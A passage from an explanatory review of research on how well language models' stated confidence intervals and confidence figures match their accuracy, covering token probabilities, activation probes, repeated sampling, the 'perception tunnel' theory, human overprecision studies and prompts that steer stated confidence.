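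It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the model alone. Epstein and colleagues describe an optional step that flattens or sharpens the probabilities by an amount chosen using the training questions. They present the method as needing no training questions, but don't say whether the published figures include this step. If the figures include it, some of the improvement came from the known answers to those questions.

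Higher coverage also doesn't show that token probabilities can be used to identify the questions a model is likely to get wrong. Epstein and colleagues instead widened all the stated intervals by the same amount, chosen on the training questions, and got scores of 20.78, 42.68 and 108.98. These were better than the scores from token probabilities at every level.

Token probabilities can also be badly overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* had models judge each of the four options of a multiple-choice question separately. Only one option can be right, so the four probabilities should add up to 100%. The average total was above 100% for every way of measuring confidence, including P(True), which comes from token probabilities. It was roughly 198% to 315% when the prompt presented the options as the model's own answers.

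### Why GPT-4o kept giving the same standard deviation

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review by Steyvers and Peters, which found that the confidence models put into words is generally less reliable than the confidence recoverable from their token probabilities. The closest comparison for numerical estimates is in *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior* (2025), where Gong and Castro Fernandez gave GPT-4o descriptions of 2,096 pairs of variables and asked for the correlation, from −1 to 1, between the variables in each pair.

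In one version, GPT-4o stated a mean and a standard deviation, and the 95% intervals that the researchers calculated from them contained 49.1% of the true correlations. In another, GPT-4o gave only a correlation, and the researchers built a smoothed distribution from the probabilities of the different numbers it could have written. The 95% intervals from this distribution contained 59.9% of the true correlations. With so many questions, the increase is too large to be explained by chance, but part of it may come from better central estimates.

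Coverage reached 89.2% when Gong and Castro Fernandez used 300 other correlations with known values to set the amount of smoothing. But much of this improvement came from the smoothing itself. Around an estimate of 0, this smoothing gives a 95% interval from about −0.75 to 0.75. The true correlations in the test were spread almost evenly between −1 and 1, so that interval would contain about three quarters of them even if the model had no information about the variables.

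GPT-4o stated a standard deviation of 0.1 for 74% of the pairs. The researchers then replaced the variable names with random strings such as "abc123", which leave no basis for an estimate. GPT-4o predicted a correlation of exactly 0 for all 50 of these pairs and still gave a standard deviation of 0.1 for 46 of them. If every correlation from −1 to 1 were equally plausible, the correct standard deviation would be 0.58.

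Gong and Castro Fernandez think GPT-4o was describing the error in a correlation measured from a sample of 100, which is 1/√99, or about 0.1, when the true correlation is zero. When asked what sample size it had assumed, GPT-4o answered 100 every time. It may have made up that explanation afterwards, but the repeated 0.1 shows that its stated spread hardly depended on what it could know about the variables.

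The researchers don't report the token probabilities for the random strings. If those had been widely spread while the stated figure stayed at 0.1, the model would have had information it didn't state. But since GPT-4o predicted 0 all 50 times, the probabilities may have been concentrated on 0.

### Probes that read a model's activations

A probe is a small predictor that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a prompt. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* uses probes to recover the spread of a model's answers before the model writes any.

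The main experiments use Llama-2-7B, a small open model from 2023. Each prompt is a series of 3 to 40 numbers, generated from formulas such as sine waves with varying amounts of noise, and the model predicts the next number. The researchers sampled 100 answers for each series and trained a probe to predict seven percentiles of those answers from the activations in the model's last eight layers.

The 5th and 95th percentiles from the probe form a 90% range, which contained 90.5 to 91.3% of Llama-2-7B's own answers, depending on the scale of the numbers. Probes for Llama-3-8B did about as well, and those for Phi-3.5-mini covered 87.3 to 89.3%.

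This coverage measures how often the probe's range contains the model's own answers, rather than the actual next number. If nearly all of the model's answers for a series lie between 11 and 14 and the next number is 25, a range of 11 to 14 counts as a success for the probe, even though it is far too narrow as a forecast. The paper compares its probes with the actual next number only for single estimates, which were about as accurate as the average of the model's 100 answers.

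A model's activations must determine the spread of its answers in some form, since the model computes its answers from them. The probes also show that a simple predictor can estimate the spread of the full numerical answer before the model has written the first digit. But the probes' accuracy depended on the kind of data they were trained on. On real series, such as numbers of births or airline passengers, the probes' 90% ranges contained 88.5% of the model's answers when the training data came from the same collections, 82.1% when it came from other collections, and 67.7% when it consisted only of artificial series.

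The task also makes uncertainty unusually easy to find, because the values in the prompt show how much the series fluctuates, as past returns did when GPT-4o forecast stocks. A question about the silver deficit contains no such information, so a probe that works on series may not work on that kind of question.

### When does the spread of repeated answers track error?

Another approach is to ask for a single estimate 100 times and use the 5th and 95th percentiles of the answers as a 90% range. Epstein and colleagues proposed a version of this for FermiEval but didn't test it because generating so many answers would have cost too much. A 99% range would need even more answers, since it depends on the most extreme 0.5% at each end.

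The spread of the answers doesn't have to match the model's uncertainty. A forecaster might think the silver deficit could be anywhere from 70 to 170 million ounces, with 120 as the best guess. If asked for a single estimate 100 times, this forecaster could sensibly answer 120 every time. The spread reveals uncertainty only if the model gives each answer about as often as that answer is likely to be right.

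Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, encourages it to give its most common answer about as often as that answer is right. Suppose a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Giving it less often would improve the model's predictions of the text, so training should correct the mismatch. This only works if the model can tell from the question alone how likely it is to end up with each answer.

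Nakkiran and colleagues tested the idea in more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics. They sampled 50 answers to each question and compared how often the most common answer appeared with how often it was correct. Nearly all models that had only this first stage of training were well calibrated when they answered directly, including some with fewer than a billion parameters. Models trained further to be useful assistants were often overconfident. In one comparison of three versions of the same model, further training on example answers did little harm to calibration, but training on preferences between answers made it much worse.

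In mathematics, step-by-step reasoning weakened the match between how often a model gave its most common answer and how often that answer was right, even without further training. On easier problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but the model gave it much less than 100% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues expected a mismatch because a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it.

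The commercial models in the interval tests have all had further training, so these results give little reason to trust the spread of their answers. The experiments also measured only how often the most common answer was right, whereas a 95% interval depends on the rare answers at the edges. A model could give its most common answer at the right rate and still give the others too often or too rarely.

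### When a model repeats the same mistake

If a model gives the same wrong number every time, a range built from its answers has no width and misses the truth at every confidence level. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied such errors by sampling 15 answers to each question. Across models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models got larger, but repeated errors did not, and in some cases they became slightly more common.

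They measured how well the spread of answers separates wrong answers from right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, the score was 0.88 when the wrong answers varied and 0.46 when the model repeated the same wrong answer. This drop is largely a matter of definition, since a repeated error has no spread to detect. The score for a probe of the model's activations fell less, from 0.92 to 0.79, so the activations still held some information about errors that the answers didn't reveal.

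Adding a probe of a different model that had read the same answer raised this from 0.79 to 0.87. Tan and colleagues note that different models rarely share repeated errors, so a second model can supply information the first lacks.

When a model gets a problem wrong more than once, reasoning seems to make it more likely to repeat the same wrong answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, sampled eight answers to each problem from two Qwen3 models, with and without reasoning. For the larger model on a set of mathematics problems, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched was 30% without reasoning and 49% with it. The chance rose in all ten comparisons, across two models and five tests. It also rose when the comparison was limited to problems that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning, in all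 nine cases with enough such problems. Reasoning still made errors less common overall.

Token probabilities may also mean something different after reasoning. When the smaller Qwen3 model gave its final answer a higher probability, the answer was more likely to be right with reasoning off but more likely to be wrong with reasoning on. Althoubi studied answers that were either right or wrong, not intervals, but the result is a reason to doubt that FermiEval's method would work on a model that reasons before answering.

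Rewording a question can reveal uncertainty that the probabilities from a single prompt miss. *What Language Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) asked Gemma-2-27B whether various features raise or lower an outcome such as income. Predictions built on these estimates were better when uncertainty was measured by variation across rephrased prompts than by how evenly the model split its probability between the two answers (average scores of 0.714 and 0.661, where 0.5 is chance).

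### Can a model report its own spread?

Nakkiran and colleagues also trained small add-ons for Qwen2.5 models to predict the distribution of the model's own answers from the question alone. This worked better for direct answers than for answers after step-by-step reasoning, and the models that learned it well were also better calibrated. Some models can therefore learn to report how their answers vary, but because this took training, the experiment doesn't show that a prompt would be enough.

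No published study seems to have compared a model's stated intervals with the spread of its repeated estimates on the same questions. An experimenter could ask a model for a single estimate 100 times per question and, in separate conversations, for a 90% interval. If the estimates varied more on questions where the errors were larger, but the stated intervals did not widen, the model would have information about its uncertainty that its intervals left out. The spread could not have improved the intervals if the estimates clustered tightly around wrong values.

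Judging by its token probabilities on FermiEval, GPT-4o-mini probably has at least some information about its uncertainty. But researchers had to add up those probabilities to extract it, and the model can't look up its own token probabilities during a conversation. To give a good 90% interval, it would have to have learned another way to turn its uncertainty into two bounds.

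## Why might the requested level have so little effect?

Epstein and colleagues propose that GPT-4o-mini's coverage stays flat across requested confidence levels because the model uses only part of its belief each time it answers. The model may instead add a usual margin to its best guess, treat the percentage the way people do, or give narrow ranges because its training rewarded precise-sounding answers.

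### The perception tunnel

Epstein and colleagues propose a "perception tunnel", an assumption that would account for their results. Under this assumption, the model has a full probability distribution for a quantity, but each reply draws on only one slice of it, as if the rest did not exist. The slice always holds the same share b of the total probability, but its position changes at random from one reply to the next.

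Suppose b is 0.65. One reply might use the part of the belief between its 10th and 75th percentiles, and the next reply the part between the 30th and 95th. To give a 90% interval, the model cuts off 5% of the probability in that part at each end. Since 5% of 0.65 is 3.25 percentage points, the first reply's bounds lie at the 13.25th and 71.75th percentiles of the full belief. The interval therefore holds 58.5% of the full belief's probability instead of 90%.

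The same steps work for any slice. If the slice starts at point s on a scale from 0 to 1, and the requested level is c, the bounds lie at

lower: s + b(1 − c)/2

upper: s + b − b(1 − c)/2

Subtracting one from the other removes s and leaves b × c. If the full belief is sound, this is also the coverage:

coverage = b × c

The paper's appendix divides by b at this step instead of multiplying. That must be a misprint, because dividing by b = 0.65 would put 138% of the probability inside a 90% interval.

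As the requested level approaches 100%, coverage approaches b, so Epstein and colleagues suggest estimating b as the value at which coverage stops rising. For GPT-4o-mini on FermiEval, that value is about 0.65.

| Requested level | Predicted coverage, b = 0.65 | Observed coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 63% |
| 95% | 62% | 59% |
| 99% | 64% | 64% |

The theory fits decently, but a constant 62% would fit at least as well. The theory predicts a rise of 6 points between the 90% and 99% levels, and the observed rise was 1 point. With 500 questions, that observed rise has a standard error of about 3 points if the runs were independent, so the FermiEval results can't rule out either the theory or a constant.

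The theory still predicts that a model responds to the requested level. If the belief follows a bell curve and the slice comes from the middle of it, the interval should widen by a factor of 1.7 between 60% and 95%. But the 99% interval should be only 1.13 times as wide as the 90% interval, compared with 1.57 times for a model that uses its whole belief. FermiEval covered only the range of levels where the theory predicts little change.

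### A harder test at 60% and 95%

Bahaj and colleagues requested levels much further apart. Under the theory, coverage at 60% should be 0.63 times coverage at 95% (0.60/0.95). This holds for any value of b, even if b differs between questions, as the theory allows. The table applies this ratio to GPT-4o-mini's results with plain prompts.

| Questions | Observed at 95% | Predicted at 60% | Observed at 60% |
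|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | 21.1% | 13.4% | 17.0% |
| Medical | 60.3% | 38.1% | 60.4% |
| MMLU | 67.1% | 42.3% | 68.9% |

The predictions for the medical and MMLU questions are more than 20 points too low. The theory also implies that coverage should never exceed the requested level, because a slice can't hold more than the whole belief. But on MMLU, coverage was 69% at a requested 60%, and 81% with step-by-step prompts.

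The theory assumes that the model's belief is continuous, but many of these questions have whole-number answers. If a model is certain that a vaccine course has 3 doses, every slice of its belief contains only the number 3, so the formula doesn't apply.

The prediction also holds less well when a model is less certain about a whole-number answer. Suppose a model gives 3 doses a probability of 50%, and 2 and 4 doses 25% each. With b at 0.65, its replies to a 60% request would be "2 to 3", "3 to 3" or "3 to 4", depending on the slice, and average coverage would be 67%. For a 95% request, some replies would widen to "2 to 4", and coverage would be 83%. Whole numbers can push coverage above the requested level and make it rise less steeply, but in this example it still rises by 16 points. FermiEval's answers are whole-number exponents, so the formula is only approximate there too.

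GPT-4o-mini would have to have known most of the answers exactly for its coverage to be completely flat. For the medical questions, the theory fits if the model was certain and right about 58% of the answers and b was only 0.1 on the rest. Coverage would then be about 61% at a requested 60% and 62% at a requested 95%, close enough to the observed figures for chance to explain the difference.

The interval widths make this unlikely. If the model had been certain of 58% of the answers, its intervals for them should have had zero width. But its average relative width on the medical questions was at least 0.40, so the other 42% of the intervals would have needed to average 0.95. When both bounds are positive, the upper bound would then be about 20 times the lower one. Intervals that wide would be unlikely to miss nine answers out of ten. GPT-4o-mini more likely put a margin around many answers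 it could have given exactly, which the perception tunnel doesn't explain.

### Do repeated intervals reveal different slices?

If each reply uses a different slice of the model's belief, asking the same question many times should reveal the whole belief. Epstein and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a researcher could recover the right 90% interval by taking the 5th percentile of the lower bounds and the 95th percentile of the upper bounds.

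If b is 0.65, the lower bounds are spread evenly between the 3.25th and 38.25th percentiles of the full belief, depending on where the slice falls. The point 5% of the way along this range is 1.75 percentage points above its start, at exactly the 5th percentile. Other values of b give the same result, so the researcher doesn't need to know b. Epstein and colleagues did not try this on a model.

Bahaj and colleagues ran an experiment that provides a rough test. For each question, they took three of GPT-4o-mini's replies at the same requested level and merged them into one interval, from the lowest lower bound to the highest upper bound. Three slices in random positions should, on average, span half the distance that a slice can move, which adds (1 − b)/2 to coverage. These are the results at 95%:

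| Questions | One interval | Three merged, predicted | Three merged, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | 21% | 60% | 36% |
| Medical | 60% | 79% | 71% |
| MMLU | 67% | 82% | 76% |

Merging helped less than the theory predicts, though the gap would shrink if the random draws sometimes picked the same reply twice. Merging nine replies from all five levels raised coverage to 82% on the medical questions and 85% on MMLU, close to the predicted 82% and 83%. On FinQA, coverage reached only 55%, compared with a predicted 80%, but the prompts there may have left out the financial reports. If so, the model's full belief was probably poor too.

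The bounds clearly move between replies, as a theory of random slices predicts. This is only weak evidence for the theory, because ordinary randomness in a model's answers would also move them.

The theory fits the newer models in QuantSightBench better. If coverage is b × c, where c is the requested level, the shortfall is (1 − b) × c, which grows with the requested level. With b at 0.78, requests for 80, 90 and 95% would give coverage of 62, 70 and 74%, which is 18, 20 and 21 points too low. Qin and Andriushchenko also found that the shortfall grew with the level. The perception tunnel, which Epstein and colleagues propose for language models in general, may therefore fit models that respond partially to the requested level better than it fits GPT-4o-mini. But a partial response for any other reason would produce nearly the same figures.

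### Can reasoning narrow a belief?

Epstein and colleagues also suggest that written reasoning could make a model too sure. Asked how much all the ants on Earth weigh, a model might start from the number of ants or from their weight relative to humans. Once it has written out one calculation, it becomes much less likely to give an answer that the other would have produced, so its uncertainty shrinks without any new information. They argue that this effect is stronger when the model always chooses its most probable wording, and that combining many separately reasoned answers would reduce it.

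This could explain some overprecision. GPT-4o-mini's intervals on MMLU became slightly narrower with step-by-step prompts, although their coverage rose. This explanation can't account for the flat coverage that Bahaj and colleagues found with plain prompts, which asked only for the two bounds.

### A customary margin

A simpler possibility is that the model makes a best guess and adds a customary margin, such as 20% on either side, without using the percentage in the prompt. The intervals would then be equally wide at every requested level, and coverage would depend only on how good the guesses were. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 20% margin contains 95% of the answers when the standard deviation of the errors is 10%, 68% when it is 20%, and 31% when it is 50%. Coverage on any set of questions would stay the same whatever level was requested, and it would be too high on easy sets and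 too low on hard ones, much like GPT-4o-mini's.

People use margins of this kind. *Better Sure than Safe?* (Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken, 2004) reproduces a guideline from NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory for estimating the work a software project will take. Once the team has specified the requirements, the range is from half to twice the estimate. By the end of system testing, it narrows to between the estimate divided by 1.05 and the estimate multiplied by 1.05. The margin depends on the stage of the project, and the guideline includes no confidence level.

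The closest evidence from a model comes from Gong and Castro Fernandez, who found that GPT-4o tended to give a standard deviation of 0.1 for correlations, even when random strings replaced the variable names. However, the model was giving standard deviations rather than intervals, and it wasn't asked for different confidence levels.

In the test by Bahaj and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini can't have used the same margin for every question, because its average relative widths correspond to margins of roughly 40% on either side for FinQA, 30% for the medical questions and 20% for MMLU. It could still have used a customary margin for each kind of quantity, with a larger one for company finances than for drug doses. The prompt's instruction to set the bounds further apart when unsure may also have had some effect.

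Publishing the individual intervals would help to test this explanation. If it is right, the margins should cluster at round figures such as 10, 20 and 50%, and the same question should get the same margin at 60% and 95% confidence. The margin should also depend little on how much information the model has about the question. A researcher could require the model to give ranges for the lengths of the Nile and an invented river. A model that adds 10% on either side in both cases would be relying on habit, since it has no information about the invented river.

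Models may stop relying on a customary margin when they are given data. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o a stock's past returns, its lower bounds closely followed those returns. The newer models in QuantSightBench widened their intervals at higher confidence levels, so they don't use a single margin either. But they could have a customary margin for each level, such as 15% for an 80% interval and 25% for a 95% interval. Such a model would respond to the instruction without drawing on its own uncertainty, and its intervals would still be too narrow on hard questions.

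### People also disregard the level

Jørgensen and colleagues tested whether people give wider intervals when asked for a higher confidence level. They asked 105 students on an introductory programming course to estimate how many hours a programming task would take them, with a minimum and a maximum. After briefly explaining confidence levels, they split the students into four groups and asked each group for a different level. They calculated relative width by dividing each interval's width by the student's estimate.

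| Requested level | Students | Median relative width | Expected under a bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 75% | 26 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 24 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 27 | 0.7 | 3.1 |

The last column starts from the 50% group's width. The students' estimates ranged from under 10 hours to over 1,000, and the groups were small, so a slight widening could have gone unnoticed, but a nearly fourfold one would not have.

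Each student saw only one confidence level. Jørgensen and colleagues warn that the result doesn't mean people can't tell 50% from 99%, and they expect most software developers would give a wider interval at 99% if asked for both. Tests on language models usually have the same design, with each request in a separate conversation, so the model has no other level to compare it with.

In interviews, several software professionals said they gave little thought to the percentage when setting a minimum and a maximum. Some saw the two figures as absolute limits, and others as "almost certain".

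In five experiments, Teigen and Jørgensen (2005, *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*) found that people gave intervals of much the same width at high and low confidence levels, whether the instructions used numbers or words. People asked for 90% intervals could feel only 50% sure of them, or less, and coverage was lower still. Langnickel and Zeisberger (2016, *Do we measure overconfidence?*) also found that changing the requested level did not change how confident people felt about their intervals.

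Low coverage can come from failing to apply the requested level or from being too sure of the intervals, and these results separate the two errors. Suppose a person is asked for 90% intervals, gives intervals they feel 50% sure of, and is right 40% of the time. Of the 50-point shortfall, 40 points come from not applying the requested level and 10 from being too sure. A researcher could look for the same split in a model by showing it its own 95% intervals, each in a new conversation, and asking how likely the interval is to contain the answer. If a model whose 95% intervals have 60% coverage answered "60%" on average, its main problem would be failing to apply the requested level.

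People who give equally wide intervals at every confidence level can also look well calibrated at one of them. According to *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020), Budescu and Du found that people's 90% intervals were too narrow, their 70% intervals about right and their 50% intervals too wide. GPT-4o-mini's medical intervals followed a similar pattern.

People's beliefs also seem to be too narrow. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, Soll and Klayman (2004) asked people for ranges for facts such as the year of the first hot air balloon flight. The ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been. If errors follow a bell curve, a 90% interval that narrow contains the answer about half the time.

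They also identify inconsistency in the widths people set as a smaller cause. Suppose the right 90% interval has a margin of 10, but a person gives a margin of 5 half the time and 15 the other half. The average width is right, but coverage falls to 79%, because narrowing an interval excludes more correct answers than widening it by the same amount adds. Language models' bounds also vary between replies, so inconsistency may explain some of their shortfall too.

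### Why people keep their ranges narrow

In three studies reported in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) had people rank estimates by preference. They propose that people trade accuracy for informativeness when making judgements. If someone asks how large the silver deficit will be, "between 1 and 1,000 million ounces" is almost sure to be right but of little use. "Between 110 and 130 million" is much more informative, and may be the better answer even at a considerable risk of being wrong. Yaniv and Foster (1997) apply this trade-off to confidence intervals, arguing that researchers should consider what the people who receive an estimate need from it. If usefulness largely determines an interval's width, changing the requested level from 60% to 95% may have little effect.

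People can strongly prefer narrow ranges. Jørgensen and colleagues showed 37 software professionals the effort estimates of two imaginary developers for five tasks. Both developers claimed 90% confidence. One gave narrow intervals, and three of the five contained the actual effort. The other gave much wider intervals, and four of the five contained it. As managers, 35 of the 37 preferred the developer with the narrow intervals, and 29 thought that developer knew more about the tasks. Eleven thought the developer with the narrow intervals also knew more about the uncertainty, while 17 chose the other. In an interview, a developer said that others would take very wide intervals for "a total lack of competence".

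The conflict is worst for people who know little. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that even when people were free to choose how precise to be, they often gave answers more precise than their confidence justified in order to stay informative, particularly when their knowledge was poor. When they had the option to answer "don't know", they could avoid the conflict. FermiEval offers no such option, since its prompt requires the model to end with two bounds.

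A language model could have picked up this behaviour from human writing. Many of the ranges people write probably reflect what readers find useful, and writers rarely give a range for the same quantity at both 60% and 95% confidence. Training text like this would contain many examples of how wide a range usually is, but few of how its width should change with the confidence level.

Still, similar behavior in people and models doesn't prove a shared cause. The hard-easy effect, for example, appears in both, but it would arise in any forecaster whose confidence tracks accuracy only loosely. Michael and colleagues do attribute another similarity, the preference for round figures, to imitation. Among models without a reasoning stage, 91% of the confidence percentages were multiples of five, compared with 61% among reasoning models. Even if that explanation is right, it doesn't show that models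 also learned to disregard a requested level by imitation. A model could also give the same width at every level because it never learned to calculate an interval, whether or not the answer is informative.

### What further training might contribute

Michael and colleagues suggest that training on people's preferences between answers could make models state higher confidence, if users prefer assured answers. They did not test this in their study.

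More direct evidence comes from Nakkiran and colleagues, who found that such training made calibration much worse. But they measured how often a model's most common answer was right, so their result shows only that it can make a model's answers too uniform, not that it narrows the intervals a model states or stops them from widening at higher levels.

The survey of software professionals suggests how both could happen. If the people who judge a model's answers also prefer narrow ranges, training would reward narrowness. In a second scenario, the two developers gave the same intervals, three of which contained the actual effort, but one claimed 90% confidence and the other 60%. The managers had no clear preference. Fifteen chose the developer who claimed 90% and 14 chose the one who claimed 60%, although only the 60% claim matched the results. Training on judgments like these would do little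 to make a model match the width of its intervals to the requested level. But the survey had only 37 participants, none of whom were judging a language model.

Testing models before and after each stage of training would be more informative. If a model that has only learned from text already gives intervals of equal width at 60% and 95%, preference training can't be the original cause, and imitation or a customary margin becomes more likely. If the widths differ at first and converge only after preference training, that training is the cause. Epstein and colleagues' results can't settle this, because they tested their three open models only after further training. A model that has only learned from text may not follow instructions reliably, so researchers would need to show it a few completed examples first. Those examples should use unrelated quantities and show only one confidence level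 each, because a pair of 60% and 95% intervals for the same quantity would teach the model the response the test is meant to measure.

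## Which other instructions change the confidence a model states?

GPT-4o-mini's coverage hardly changed when the requested confidence level rose from 60% to 95%. The model may be unable to follow any instruction about confidence, or it may only have trouble turning a percentage into two bounds. Tests of other instructions help distinguish these possibilities. Most of these tests use verbalized confidence.

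To follow an instruction about confidence, a model must be able to change its stated figure and to change it in the requested direction, such as downwards when the prompt asks for caution. For the figure to become more trustworthy, the change must also bring it closer to the model's accuracy, which usually means lowering it most for wrong answers. A model that takes 20 points off every figure has moved in the right direction, but its figures still don't help identify which answers to doubt.

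### Hints and second attempts

Bahaj and colleagues changed GPT-4o-mini's intervals in two ways other than changing the requested confidence level. In one test, they added a hint such as "I vaguely remember the answer is", followed by a random interval. In the other, they showed the model three of its earlier intervals for the same question, described them as answers from a group of people, and asked it to pick the best and then propose a better one. The table shows coverage averaged over the five requested confidence levels.

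| Questions | Plain prompt | With a hint | Picked from three | New proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | 18.3% | 44.6 to 49.6% | 18.1% | 14.9% |
| Medical | 60.3% | 60.5 to 69.2% | 60.6% | 51.0% |
| MMLU | 68.0% | 63.7 to 68.8% | 67.5% | 58.9% |

The large gain on FinQA is weak evidence of a change in confidence. The team meant the hints to mislead the model but, as they acknowledge, generated them around the correct answer. If a model would have answered "10 to 12%" and the hint is "25 to 35%", copying the hint moves the centre of the interval by 19 points, whatever the model's confidence. The hints also didn't make the model respond to the requested confidence level. With the hint "I think the answer should be", coverage on FinQA was 50.0% at a requested 60% and 50.7% at 95%.

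On all three sets, coverage was lowest when the hint came from a textbook, and on MMLU it was 4 points lower than with no hint. GPT-4o-mini may have copied the textbook's interval more often, even when that interval was wrong, but the study doesn't report how often the model adopted a hint.

The model's new intervals were worse than the ones they were supposed to improve. Three different intervals for the same question suggest uncertainty, so a sensible reviewer would often widen the range. On the medical questions, merging three intervals raised coverage to 71%, while the model's proposals reached only 51%. Asking for a better interval may have led the model to give a narrower one.

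### Prompts that ask for caution or boldness

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SteerConf*, told models directly to be more or less confident. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3, which newer models have since replaced, and seven sets of questions on subjects such as arithmetic, law and sport. The model gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. One prompt was neutral, and the other four added instructions. These are the changes in GPT-3.5's average confidence compared with the neutral prompt, in percentage points:

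| Prompt | Main instruction | Average change | Range over the seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very cautious | Give low confidence on almost all answers | −19.7 | −26.0 to −14.7 |
| Cautious | Avoid high confidence in a wrong answer | −0.8 | −1.6 to 0.0 |
| Confident | Avoid low confidence in a right answer | −1.1 | −1.8 to −0.1 |
| Very confident | Give high confidence on almost all answers | +1.9 | −0.7 to +5.4 |

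GPT-3.5 could clearly lower its stated confidence when the prompt more or less dictated the result. The milder prompts, which required judgement about which answers were right, had almost no effect. Asking for a little more confidence even lowered its stated confidence slightly on every set. Both mild prompts also told the model that it was making important decisions, which may be why they had the same effect.

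The very confident prompt had less room to raise GPT-3.5's confidence, because it was already far above the model's accuracy. On a set of counting problems, GPT-3.5 stated 100% confidence in answers that were right only half the time.

Lowering an overconfident model's average stated confidence is an improvement, but it doesn't require any ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Two common measures help separate a change in average confidence from a change in that ability. Expected calibration error groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gaps between each group's confidence and accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Taking 20 points off every figure can greatly reduce the calibration error but leaves AUROC unchanged.

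On the counting problems, Zhou and colleagues report that the very cautious prompt reduced calibration error by 16% and increased AUROC by 29%. AUROC was about 50% with the neutral prompt, so it rose to about 65% if the increase is relative, or 79% if it is in percentage points. With the cautious prompt, answers with a stated confidence of 100% were right about 90% of the time, and those at 10% were right about 10% of the time. The prompt had therefore lowered confidence mostly on wrong answers. This is the best evidence here that an instruction can make a model's stated confidence more informative about whether its answers are right, but it comes from one model on one set of questions, which the paper uses as its opening example.

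### What the researchers' arithmetic adds

The paper's main results don't come from a single instruction. Zhou and colleagues put each question to the model with all five prompts and calculated a new confidence:

new confidence = average confidence × agreement of the answers × consistency of the confidence figures

Suppose the five figures are 70, 94, 95, 94 and 97%, and four of the five answers agree. The average is 90% and the agreement is 0.8. The consistency is 1 / (1 + standard deviation / average), or 0.90. The new confidence is the product of these three numbers, about 65%, which the model never stated itself.

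Without step-by-step reasoning, this method cut GPT-3.5's average calibration error from 41.8% to 20.7%. The very cautious prompt alone might have achieved nearly as much. If GPT-3.5 was overconfident at every level and its accuracy stayed the same, lowering its confidence by 19.7 points would have reduced the error to about 22% at best.

Since agreement and consistency can't exceed 1, the formula can only lower the average confidence. That helps an overconfident model but can worsen the calibration of one that is well calibrated. For GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning, the method raised the calibration error from 6.1% to 9.3% on business ethics questions and from 6.6% to 8.4% on questions about dates. The average error over all seven question sets still fell.

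Some of the improvement in AUROC also came from asking repeatedly rather than from asking for caution or boldness. GPT-3.5's AUROC with step-by-step reasoning was 56.4% on five of the sets. It rose to 73.0% when the researchers repeated one prompt and used the agreement between the answers, and to 75.4% with the five different prompts. For Llama 3, repetition accounted for about half of the gain.

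### Rewording the request

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-4o, the same questions with ten different wordings of the instruction to answer. None of the wordings was meant to affect confidence. When the answers had the same meaning, verbalized confidence had a standard deviation of only 1 to 2 points across the wordings. Renda and colleagues tried to improve numerical distributions by changing the model's role in the prompt, which had similarly little effect.

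But verbalized confidence was almost as steady when it should have changed. Xia and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and compared the confidence for answers with different meanings. After allowing for the ordinary variation between equivalent answers, verbalized confidence differed by only 3 to 8 points, and this difference hardly changed when only one of the two answers was right. P(True), which uses the model's token probabilities, differed by 18 to 28 points, and by more when only one answer was right.

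On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the models' verbalized confidence had a calibration error of 61 points, so its stability under rewording did not show that it was accurate. If a model states about the same confidence for right and wrong answers, asking for caution can bring its average confidence closer to its accuracy. But the figure becomes useful for an individual question only if the model also starts stating higher confidence for right answers than for wrong ones.

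Changing the scale can have a larger effect than rewording. Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4-turbo for a confidence score on 187 questions about cause and effect, and it gave 95 or more for 78% of its answers. When they asked for fair betting odds instead, it gave odds of 1:1 or lower every time. Read as odds of being right, these imply a probability of at most 50%. But bookmakers quote low odds for a likely winner, so the new format may have changed how the model interpreted the question, and its low odds may have meant high confidence.

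### Whose answer is it?

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* changed who appeared to have written an answer without changing the answer. The researchers put each option of a multiple-choice question in either the model's own turn or the user's message, then asked the model how likely that option was to be right. They tested GPT-5.2 and six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The table shows how many points confidence and calibration error rose when the answer appeared to be the model's own.

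| Measure of confidence | Open models: confidence | Open models: error | GPT-5.2: confidence | GPT-5.2: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 7.7 |
| Percentage | 18.1 | 17.9 | 11.2 | 8.7 |
| Words from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 26.1 | 22.2 | 11.3 |

The effect varied widely between models. For stated percentages, the difference was 35.4 points for the larger Qwen3 model and 1.5 points for the larger Llama model. The effect also appeared on mathematics problems with numerical answers, where it averaged 10.1 points for stated percentages but was below 2 points for the larger Qwen3 and Gemma models.

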